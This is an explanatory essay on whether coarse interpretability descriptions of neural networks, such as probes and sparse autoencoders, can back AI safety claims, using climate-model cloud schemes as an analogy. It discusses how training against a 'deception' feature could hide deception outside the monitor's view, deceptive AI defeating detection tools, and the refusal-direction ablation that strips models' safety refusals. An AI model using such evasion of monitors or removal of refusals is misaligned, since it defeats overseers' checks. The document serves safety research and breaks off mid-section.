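# Can coarse-grained descriptions of a neural network support safety claims when fine-scale details matter?

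## What climate models and network descriptions leave out

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down the network's rules or can simply read them off the finished program. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover them. It nearly always produces a coarse description, which uses far fewer variables than the network has. Developers and outside evaluators would like to base safety claims on these descriptions. A safety claim is a statement that a specified harmful behaviour stays below a stated rate or size under stated conditions.

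A coarse description can fail to support a safety claim because it discards fine-scale detail. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a chatbot gives deliberately false answers in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. At one point inside the chatbot, the network computes 4,096 numbers for each piece of text. The developer's description replaces them with a few dozen labelled patterns, and the one labelled "deception" does not appear in 50,000 test conversations. The claim follows only if the network cannot produce a deliberate falsehood through the remainder, which is whatever the patterns leave out. Evidence about the patterns alone does not rule that out.

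Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. No computer can simulate every cloud on Earth, so climate models use approximate formulas instead, and scientists have long documented where those formulas go wrong. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to neural networks, and some differences between the two cases make the problem easier for neural networks while others make it harder.

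### Clouds inside a grid cell

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes called grid cells, stacked in layers from the ground up. For each cell, it stores a few averages, such as temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. It then uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate, in short time steps, how air, heat and water pass between neighbouring cells. These equations directly simulate motions that span several cells, which modellers call resolved. Schneider, Leung and Wills, in *Optimizing climate models with process-knowledge, resolution, and AI*, put the shortest wave a model can resolve at about seven times the grid spacing. The model has to represent the effect of anything smaller with a parameterization, a formula that estimates that effect from the cell's averages.

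Many atmospheric processes are smaller than the grid cells of a climate model. Climate models typically had an atmospheric grid spacing of 200 to 400 km in the mid-2000s and 100 to 200 km in the late 2010s, while an ordinary cumulus cloud is less than a kilometre across. In *Learning About Structural Errors in Models of Complex Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Levine and colleagues (2024) count 13 orders of magnitude between cloud droplets and planetary waves, with important processes throughout that range.

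Finer grids improve climate models slowly and require much more computation. Schneider and colleagues estimate that going from a spacing of 15 km to 1.5 km takes 1,000 times as much computation and raises the resolved share of the energy in vertical air motion, which makes clouds, from 7% to 43%. In 2022 the US Department of Energy ran a flagship model at about 3 km on what was then the world's most powerful supercomputer, and the low clouds were still missing. In Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026), Schneider estimates that capturing them would take 100 billion times the computing power now available.

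The missing clouds matter because clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat. If emissions continue at their current rate, some models predict about 2 °C of warming over the next 50 years or so, and others 6 °C. According to Quanta Magazine, more than half of this variation comes from how the models treat clouds. The magazine quotes the cloud physicist George Matheou as saying that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover shifts the predicted warming by several degrees. According to Schneider and colleagues, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy budget by about 4 watts per square metre, while models' typical errors in simulating today's energy flows are on the order of 10 watts per square metre.

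### Same humidity, different cloud

One of the simplest parameterizations in use estimates the cloudy fraction of a cell from its average relative humidity, which is the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold. Sundqvist and colleagues published it in 1989, and the cloud scheme in ICON, a climate model developed in Germany, is based on it. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, write it in a form equivalent to

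$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{RH_{sat} - RH}{RH_{sat} - RH_0}}$$

Here C is the cloudy fraction and RH is the average humidity. The cell has no cloud when RH is below the threshold RH₀, and it is overcast when RH reaches RH_sat. The threshold varies with height, and the scheme has four adjustable numbers.

Cloud can appear in a grid cell whose average humidity is well under 100% because the cell is not uniform. *The parametrization of cloud cover*, a set of lecture notes from ECMWF, the European weather centre, explains that a cell can be partly cloudy only if humidity or temperature varies inside it, so that some of the air is saturated and the rest is not.

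The square root comes from assuming that total water varies across the cell, with values spread evenly from Δ below its mean to Δ above it. If the air can hold at most q of vapour, any water above q condenses into cloud. The cloudy fraction C then holds q of vapour. In the clear part, the water runs evenly from q − 2Δ(1 − C) up to q, so it averages q − Δ(1 − C). Weighting the two parts by area gives a mean vapour content of q − Δ(1 − C)². Dividing by q gives RH = 1 − (Δ/q)(1 − C)², and cloud first appears at RH₀ = 1 − Δ/q. Solving for C gives the formula above with RH_sat equal to 1. The formula is therefore exact for a cell whose water has that spread, but the scheme uses the same spread for every cell at a given height. ECMWF's *Subgrid heterogeneity of clouds and precipitation* (2025) lists this assumption as the starting point of relative-humidity schemes.

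*Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) fits the scheme to data and gives realistic values for its adjustable numbers. With the values for air over the sea, the threshold is about 30% at a pressure of 800 hectopascals (roughly 2 km up) when the surface pressure is 1,000. The scheme then gives a cell with an average humidity of 80% a cloud cover of 52%. Three imaginary cells, each with an even temperature and an average humidity of exactly 80%, show what the scheme leaves out.

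| Humidity inside the cell | True cloud cover | Formula | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% everywhere | 0% | 52% | +52 |
| 100% over half the area, 60% over the rest | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| 100% over seven tenths, 33% over the rest | 70% | 52% | −18 |

*Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON* (2021) cites Walcek's 1994 observations that, at 80% humidity and pressures between 800 and 730 hectopascals, every amount of cloud cover can be nearly equally likely. If all amounts were exactly equally likely, the best estimate from humidity and pressure alone would be 50%, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 29 percentage points.

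Relative humidity is the best single predictor of cloud cover, but it predicts poorly on its own. Grundner and colleagues used several kinds of statistical model to select from 24 candidate variables, and relative humidity ranked first in all of them. An equation they found by automated search over five variables, including temperature, cloud water and cloud ice, accounted for 94% of the variance in cloud cover in a high-resolution simulation.

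### Weights, activations and what a description keeps

A network's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. A language model breaks text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative results with zero), and passes the new list on. Some layers also mix the lists of different tokens. A model of moderate size might have 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each, which makes 131,072 activations for one token and about 131 million for a text of 1,000 tokens.

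No one can reason about 131 million numbers, so researchers keep a few quantities and drop the rest. They may keep one direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations that tends to be large when, say, the text is about chemistry. They may also train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call a direction or pattern a feature when they take it to stand for something meaningful. The remainder is what is left of the activations after subtracting what the features reproduce.

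The humidity problem occurs even in a toy network. Suppose a layer has only two activations, x and y, and a description keeps x but omits y. One input produces the pair (3, 1) and another produces (3, −1). The description is the same for both and captures 90% of the squared length of each pair. Suppose a unit in the next layer then computes x + 4y − 4 and replaces negative results with zero. Its output is 3 for the first input and 0 for the second. This difference comes entirely from y, which the unit multiplies by 4. The size of what a description omits is a poor guide to its importance, which depends on what later layers do with it.

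### Structural error and parameter error

When a coarse description is wrong, it helps to know whether changing its parameters would fix it. Parameter error is the part of the error that better parameter values would remove. Structural error comes from the form of the description, so it remains whatever values are chosen. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines structural error as systematic mismatch with observation that persists under any parameter values, and attributes it to missing processes, simplified dynamics and imperfect formulas.

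Both problems affect the three imaginary cells. Lowering RH_sat from 95% to 90%, the fitted value over land, raises the formula's output from 52% to 59%. This is closer to the true value in the cloudiest cell but further from it in the other two. No setting can make the formula produce 0, 50 and 70% from the same input of 80%. That requires another variable, such as a measure of the spread inside the cell.

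*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of ICON, a full-scale climate model, over 20 simulated years. Two used the old humidity scheme, one tuned by hand and the other by an automatic optimizer, and their maps of cloud error were almost indistinguishable. The third used a new cloud formula with the same kind of automatic tuning. Its global error in cloud cover was 15.4% lower than that of the automatically tuned old scheme, and its error over the Southern Ocean, where low cloud is common, was lower by about three quarters. Because both versions were tuned automatically, most of that gain must come from the form of the formula. But a good deal of error remained, particularly near the poles.

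Tuning can also make structural error harder to find. Golaz and colleagues warned in 2007, in a summary reprinted in *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017), that fitting parameters to data may hide faults in a model's equations. Averaging can hide errors too. Too much cloud in one region and too little in another can produce a reasonable global mean, which is why Yang and colleagues compare their model with observations one latitude band at a time. This is a more serious problem for a safety claim than for an energy budget, because regional cloud errors do partly offset each other, whereas needless caution in one conversation does not undo the harm from an answer in another.

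Both parameter error and structural error also occur in descriptions of neural networks. In the toy network, keeping x was a parameter error, because a description that keeps x + 4y instead predicts the unit's output exactly. If the network also has a second unit that computes x − 4y − 4, predicting both units takes two independent numbers, and no single direction supplies them. A description with one direction then has structural error, which more data or a longer search for the best direction will not fix.

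### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The lesson that carries over best from climate models to neural networks is that coarse variables can omit information needed for prediction. If two fine-scale states of the atmosphere, or of a network's activations, share a coarse description but lead to different outcomes, no formula that uses only the coarse variables can predict both correctly. The opposite condition, closure, holds when the coarse variables alone are enough to predict the quantity of interest, and researchers cannot assume it in either field. Researchers in both fields also have to use their descriptions outside the conditions that produced them, since a climate model must predict a warmer world that no one has measured and a released network will receive inputs that no tester thought of.

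"Fine scale" means slightly different things for the atmosphere and for a neural network. In the atmosphere it refers to physical size, and scientists can measure how much energy there is at each length scale. Nothing in a network corresponds to length in this way, so the fine scale is whatever a given description leaves out, and a different description would leave out something else.

A neural network is much easier to measure than a cloud. Researchers sample real clouds from aircraft only occasionally, and Grundner and colleagues report that even satellite-era records of polar cloud cover have an uncertainty of up to 15%. Detailed simulations of small patches of cloud fill some of the gap, but until recently only a few dozen good ones existed. Quanta Magazine reports that a collaboration with Google then produced more than 8,000, for 500 locations in the Pacific. Anyone who has a network's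 weights can record every activation, run the same input again, and change one number to see what happens. For any input they have run, they know exactly what a coarse-grained description leaves out. But they cannot run every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens, so even complete access to the network gives them only a sample of its behaviour.

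A cloud parameterization is part of the climate model, whereas a description of a neural network normally replaces no part of the network. The parameterization's output changes the sunlight that reaches the ground, which changes temperature and humidity, which go back into the formula at the next step. Schneider and colleagues note that tiny energy imbalances can build up over some ten million steps until the simulated climate drifts, and that models with machine-learned formulas often become unstable in long runs. Errors in a network description don't accumulate in the network's behaviour, because the full network still runs, including whatever the description leaves out. But this also makes the errors harder to notice. A bad cloud formula tends to make the simulated climate visibly wrong. A bad description doesn't affect the network, so it can stay wrong indefinitely unless someone tests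 it.

Climate modellers can also use conservation laws, which have no known equivalent in interpretability. Energy and water must balance, and this rules out many formulas that fit the data. It also gives modellers a reason to trust a formula in conditions where no one has checked it. Schneider and colleagues give the example of turbulence close to the ground. Theory reduced the problem to a few unknown functions, researchers measured those over a field of wheat stubble in Kansas in 1968, and the results have worked across most of the globe. The same approach has not worked for clouds, so conservation laws don't guarantee success. The arithmetic of every layer in a neural network is known exactly, unlike the processes in a cloud. But no one knows of a quantity that every trained network must conserve from layer to layer and that would distinguish a sound description from one that fits by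 chance, so the only evidence for a description that matches recorded activations is the match itself.

The last difference is probably the most serious for safety. A network can change in response to its description if the description is used in training, whereas clouds do not change when a modeller changes the formula for them. Suppose the developer of the chatbot adds a penalty to training whenever the "deception" pattern appears. Training will lower that penalty through any change in the weights that works. It might remove the deceptive behaviour, or it might leave the behaviour in place and shift the activations behind it into the remainder. The pattern disappears in both cases. The second outcome is possible even if the network has no aim of its own, as long as the penalty measures the description and not the behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out how often it happens. Choosing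 among several finished networks by the same measurement has a weaker form of the same effect, because a network whose deception lies outside the description will pass. A developer can avoid both problems by using the description only to check the final network, and not to train it or choose it from several candidates.

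## Stating the safety claim precisely

A coarse description can be good enough for one claim and useless for another, so nobody can judge it until the developer has said exactly what claim it has to support. For example, a developer might learn from a few dozen labelled patterns which topics a chatbot's users ask about, but be unable to show from them that the chatbot almost never lies.

### Adequacy for a purpose

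The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, makes this argument about scientific models in general. Scientists can test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Testing whether the whole model is true makes little sense, because they usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. Parker distinguishes a model that achieves its purpose on one occasion from a model that is very likely to achieve its purpose whenever certain people use it in a certain way under certain conditions. A safety claim about a released chatbot needs the second kind, because one correct verdict could be luck.

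Projecting global mean temperature and projecting local rainfall are very different purposes for a climate model. In *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report, Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021) found that past projections of global surface temperature broadly match later observations. Stainforth (2007) notes that scientists can also compare such projections with simpler calculations of the planet's energy balance. Rainfall is harder to model. According to NCAR's *Understanding GCM climate change modeling and attributes, strengths, limitations*, global models already represent temperature patterns well, but their simulation of precipitation is improving only gradually.

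Rainfall in one city is even harder to predict, because it depends on clouds and storms smaller than a grid cell, and errors elsewhere cannot cancel the error there. Britain's 2009 climate projections still gave probabilities for squares 25 km across. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* cites a projected 50% chance, with medium emissions, that average summer rainfall in central London will be 20 to 30% lower in 2080. A good record on global temperature does little to support that figure. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2020), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, warn that even impressive past successes may give little reason for confidence when a model is used for a new purpose that depends on different processes or smaller-scale detail.

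Several of the newest climate models in the IPCC's 2021 report had a climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) outside the range the IPCC considered credible. The IPCC gave these models less weight when projecting temperature, but still used them to map conditions in a world 1.5, 2 or 4 °C warmer (RealClimate, 2021). A model that warms too fast reaches 2 °C too early, but its map of conditions at 2 °C may still be useful. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents this as an example of judging models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose.

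A description of a network could be in the same position. Suppose its "deception" pattern appears in only a third of the conversations where the chatbot lies, but hardly ever in conversations where it doesn't. The developer can use the pattern to find examples of lying, but not to measure how often lying happens.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that evaluators often won't be able to tell whether a climate model is adequate for the purpose they care about. Parker replies that they can look for an easier purpose that still interests them, such as showing which climate changes are possible without predicting which will happen. Similarly, a developer who cannot establish how often a network lies can still use the description to pick conversations for a person to read.

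Another difficulty arises when one team makes a description and another relies on it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when different people generate and use the data. Teams that publish sparse autoencoders for general use cannot test them against claims that nobody has made yet, so whoever makes a safety claim has to test the autoencoder against it.

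### What the claim has to specify

Parker's example of a storm-surge model shows how much a precise claim contains. Its purpose is to predict whether the sea at particular places on the US coast will exceed set danger levels within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center who follow a particular method, and the conditions include a climate like today's. To be as precise about a network, a developer has to fix:

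- the behaviour, with a rule for recognising it, since a count of deliberate falsehoods depends on how the counter separates lies from honest mistakes;
- the range of inputs, including languages, lengths and whether users may be trying to provoke the behaviour;
- the tolerance, meaning the rate or size of harm that the claim allows;
- whether the claim concerns an average, a rare event or the worst case.

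Setting the tolerance is partly a practical judgement, because an error rate that is fine for film recommendations could be unacceptable for drug doses. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment can take such concerns into account by including practical goals in the purpose.

| Kind of claim | Example for the chatbot | What would refute it |
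|---|---|---|
| Average | Its answers average at least 95 out of 100 for accuracy | A lower average over a large random sample |
| Rare event | It lies in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 | A higher rate in a large random sample |
| Worst case | It lies in no conversation within the stated range | One lie |

The average error can be low even when the errors on some inputs are large. For example, a nonnegative error measure that averages 0.05 could be 5 on one input in 100 and zero on the rest.

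A rare-event claim also depends on how often users enter each input. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot give dangerous instructions. Once someone posts that phrasing online, thousands of people may try it, and the rate that the developer measured before release no longer applies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can find such tricks, known as jailbreaks, only by trial. He hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. Saying that all jailbreaks are blocked would require a worst-case claim.

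### Zero failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If each test has probability p of failing, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. If people use the chatbot a billion times, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, which is one reason researchers are trying to estimate rare behaviour from a network's weights.

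The 300,000 figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions, and recommends starting from existing knowledge of the failure rate. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the developer treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing, the expected rate after 10,000 clean tests is about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 failures in a billion uses. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives half that.

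The bound also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the conversations users will have. If the developer made 10,000 tests by rewording each of 100 scenarios 100 times, those tests may provide little more information than 100 independent ones, for which the bound is 3%. Sometimes nobody can sample the conditions that matter. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists can test the model on other materials in other places, but if the terrain there is simpler, success is only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor.

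Counting a pattern in the description instead of the behaviour creates a further problem. In the earlier chatbot example, the "deception" pattern appeared in none of 50,000 conversations, so the upper bound on the pattern's rate is 6 in 100,000. If the pattern appears in only a fraction s of the conversations that contain a lie, the bound on lying is 6 in 100,000 divided by s, which is below the claimed limit of one lie in 10,000 conversations only if s is above 60%. The developer needs separate evidence about s that covers the kinds of lie the chatbot might tell after release.

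### A rare behaviour and an average score

Researchers often judge a description by its effect on loss, a penalty for poor prediction. They can replace the network's activations with the description's approximation and measure how much the average loss rises. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the network has a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million, and that leaving it out of the description adds 5 units of loss on that input. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 148, so the description is badly wrong there. But the average loss rises by only 0.000005. If the description's ordinary inaccuracies add 0.05, their effect is 10,000 times as large. A researcher who compares two descriptions by average loss would prefer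 the one without the behaviour if it did better by 0.00001 on everything else.

Checking individual inputs in a random test set probably won't help either. A set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing one that triggers the behaviour, whereas a billion uses would include about 1,000 such inputs. Many rare behaviours are presumably harmless, but we cannot use the average loss to distinguish them from dangerous ones. Any method for deciding which details to discard, including scale-aware interpretability, therefore has to take into account the behaviour named in the claim.

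### Showing presence and showing absence

One confirmed example is enough to show that a network can lie. A researcher can use a description that leaves out most of the network to find a possible example, then run the full network to check it. To show that the network never lies, the researcher has to rule out every way it might.

Some claims that seem to be only about the presence of a mechanism also depend on the absence of others. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives an example from an image-recognition network, where a neuron that detects curves feeds a similar neuron in a later layer. The weights between the two show that they are connected, but do not guarantee that the later neuron responds whenever the earlier one does, because some other neuron might cancel the signal. Proving that it always responds would require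 showing that no such neuron exists.

A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is there, and its strength depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a network is deceptive at 10%, and runs a test that gives no false alarms and catches 90% of deceptive networks. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If the test catches 30%, the chance falls only to about 7.2%. To lower it to 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 99.1%.

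### Nanda's case against high reliability

Supporters of interpretability often argue that a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake the internal processes behind its answers. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) accepts that looking only at behaviour has deep flaws, but argues that interpretability has equally serious ones. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

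Nanda's main reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check the tools against. Networks seem to contain some clean structure, but also a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned patterns. Nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90% or 99.99% of a network before failing to find deception was strong evidence that there was none. A capable AI might also learn to organise its computations in ways that the tools cannot interpret. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a network *is* misaligned.

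This is a forecast about AI far more capable than people, and Nanda is not very confident in it, partly because AI systems may transform the research. He also sets a high standard, tentatively suggesting a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he did not expect any other method to guarantee the absence of deception either.

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods, which could in principle meet the 99.9% standard. If three methods each catch 90% of deceptive networks and their misses are independent, only one deceptive network in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same networks, the combination still catches only 90%. A network that can recognise tests might defeat several methods at once. Nanda's pessimism therefore depends a good deal on how much the methods' misses overlap, which no one can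 measure for systems that do not yet exist.

In the replies to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a network could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden there. The description would then drive the system's behaviour, much as a cloud parameterization affects a simulated climate. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of networks they cover. Nanda added that unwanted behaviour could survive in the description itself, for example in the exact values of its features. The suggestion would remove the danger from the discarded part, but researchers would have to build such a complete description and then show that it was safe.

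### Guarantees over a bounded set of inputs

Supporters of a contrasting approach would define a limited set of inputs exactly and prove that the network produces no forbidden output for any of them, rather than make claims about everything the network might do. Such a proof would support a worst-case claim, so it would hold however rare a dangerous input might be and however hard an attacker searched within the set. If they found a failure, they would trace it to a part of the network, change that part, and prove that the change removed the failure without causing damage elsewhere in the set. Software engineers already do something similar. They cannot prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that particular routines use memory safely.

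If the set of inputs is very small, the developer can run the network on every input without needing a description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a million runs per second, checking every three-token text would take about four years, and every four-token text about 200,000 years. For longer texts, a proof has to cover many inputs at once by using regularities in the network. A coarse description might supply those regularities, but the proof would also have to limit the effect of whatever the description leaves out, on every input in the set. *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk that proposes formal proof as the basis for trusting automated explanations, lists "unstructured noise" as the remaining bottleneck.

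The developer also has to define the forbidden behaviour formally. This is easy for "never outputs a word on this list" or "never opens the valve above this pressure". Nobody has a formal definition of a deliberate falsehood that works for ordinary conversation, so this method cannot currently establish the chatbot claim. A proof also does not cover inputs outside the set, so the surrounding software has to reject them.

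These conditions are easiest to meet for a component with few possible inputs and outputs, such as a valve controller. A proof that the controller never exceeds its pressure limit could form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nanda's doubts do not apply to this kind of proof, because they concern deception by highly capable systems in unpredictable situations. But the proof would not be evidence that a chatbot is honest.

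## The coarse descriptions in use and how much each leaves out

After stating a claim, a developer decides which few quantities to keep. Researchers mostly use four kinds of description. A linear probe reduces a layer's activations to a single number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps a few dozen features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. An attribution graph traces how such features influence one another on one input, and a natural language autoencoder describes the activations in a few paragraphs of English. All four leave out a lot. Published figures for how much they leave out measure different things, and some make a description look far more complete than it is.

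### Probes and single directions

A linear probe detects a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build one for lying, a developer could record a layer's activations on 1,000 conversations that contain a lie and 1,000 that don't. An automatic fit then finds weights w and a constant b for which

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 in the first group and close to 0 in the second. Here x is the list of activations and w · x is their weighted sum. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other and uses the difference as the direction.

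A probe on 4,096 activations keeps one direction and discards the other 4,095. If the activations varied equally in every direction, it would keep about 0.02% of the variance. Researchers therefore judge a probe by how well it detects its target property, regardless of how much it discards.

Board games allow a good check because the researcher knows the true state of the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes tests on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying facts about the board, while the best SAEs scored 0.48 when researchers judged one feature at a time. On a second test that allowed combinations of features, the best SAEs scored 0.85 and the probes again scored 0.98.

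A probe's high score can still mislead. Probes scored 0.89 on castling rights even for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess. Castling rights depend partly on how far the game has gone, which the list of moves shows. A lie probe could similarly learn that the lies in its examples are short or concern particular topics. The probe also covers only the kinds of lie somebody thought to include in those examples.

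### The refusal direction

One direction can nevertheless have a large effect on behaviour. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what controls this refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions to get a set of candidate directions, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

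They then made two interventions. The first removed the direction r, scaled to length 1, from the activations at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

After the direction was removed, the models mostly stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Most of their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed very little, although their scores on a test of truthfulness fell. When the direction was added at one layer, the models began to refuse harmless requests.

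The researchers changed the direction and the model's behaviour changed with it, which is strong evidence that the direction influences refusal but does not establish closure. After they permanently removed the direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with about 80% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, but with only about 23% when the developer's default instructions came before each request. Something other than the direction must therefore have kept the model from complying with many of the requests when those instructions were present.

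Shi and colleagues describe another case of a small component having a large effect. For each word in a model's vocabulary, researchers calculated the direction in the activations that most affects the chance of producing it. The best 16 of these directions captured only 6 to 7% of the variance in the pattern for a typical concept. The researchers then swapped that small component for the matching component of a second concept, and in one task the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials. When they swapped everything except that component, the second concept appeared in the top five on 5% of trials. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment because it used a company's private versions of its models.

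### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It has an encoder, which turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which adds up the features in those amounts to produce an approximation x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

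ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the remainder. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero.

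That penalty also distorts the features the SAE keeps. Suppose an input contains one feature with true strength a, and the SAE has learned its direction exactly. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 is recorded as 4.5 and a feature of strength 0.4 is recorded as zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, a version that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. If k is 64, the 65th strongest feature goes into the remainder, however important it is.

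Both versions are less likely to learn rare features, because training minimises an average over tokens. Leaving out a feature of strength 10 that occurs on one token in a million adds 0.0001 to the average squared error. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in 100 adds 0.01, which is 100 times as much, so an SAE with room for only one of them will learn the common one.

Experiments show the same bias. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others. Two common SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Other designs recovered up to 43%. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from a real network. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough,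 but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Even a convincing label is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network uses. Researchers often score a feature by asking a language model to predict, from the feature's written description, when it will be active. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on such a test, while SAEs whose dictionary directions were frozen at random values, but whose other parts could still be trained, scored 0.87. The frozen SAEs did markedly worse on another test, which required controlling a model's behaviour in a specific task with a few changes.

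### How much of the activations an SAE misses

The usual measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained. It divides the SAE's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activations, so 0% means a perfect copy. For Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the unexplained fraction was at most 35% in a middle layer. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs with n features:

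$$\text{unexplained fraction} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives an unexplained fraction of 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, so making the dictionary 64 times as large reduces that fraction by less than a third. The fraction would never fall below 18.6%, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries anyone measured, and a different method might do better.

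In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this remainder contains. They collected about 247,000 sets of activations from ordinary text, fitted linear formulas to predict the SAE's error from the activations, and tested the formulas on held-out examples. The formulas predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. One likely reason is that the error contains many ordinary features that the SAE has not learned.

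A larger dictionary should be able to learn those features, and the predictable part did shrink as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately and found that the unpredictable part was harder to reconstruct and its features harder to explain. Each part harmed the network's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so a developer whose SAE describes some kind of text badly can't count on a larger one to fix it.

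In November 2026, a further problem came to light with the measure itself. In many language models, a few activations are enormously larger than the rest, which puts nearly all of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that copying this direction accurately is enough for an excellent score. If it holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE copies it almost perfectly, then

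$$\text{unexplained fraction overall} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained fraction elsewhere}$$

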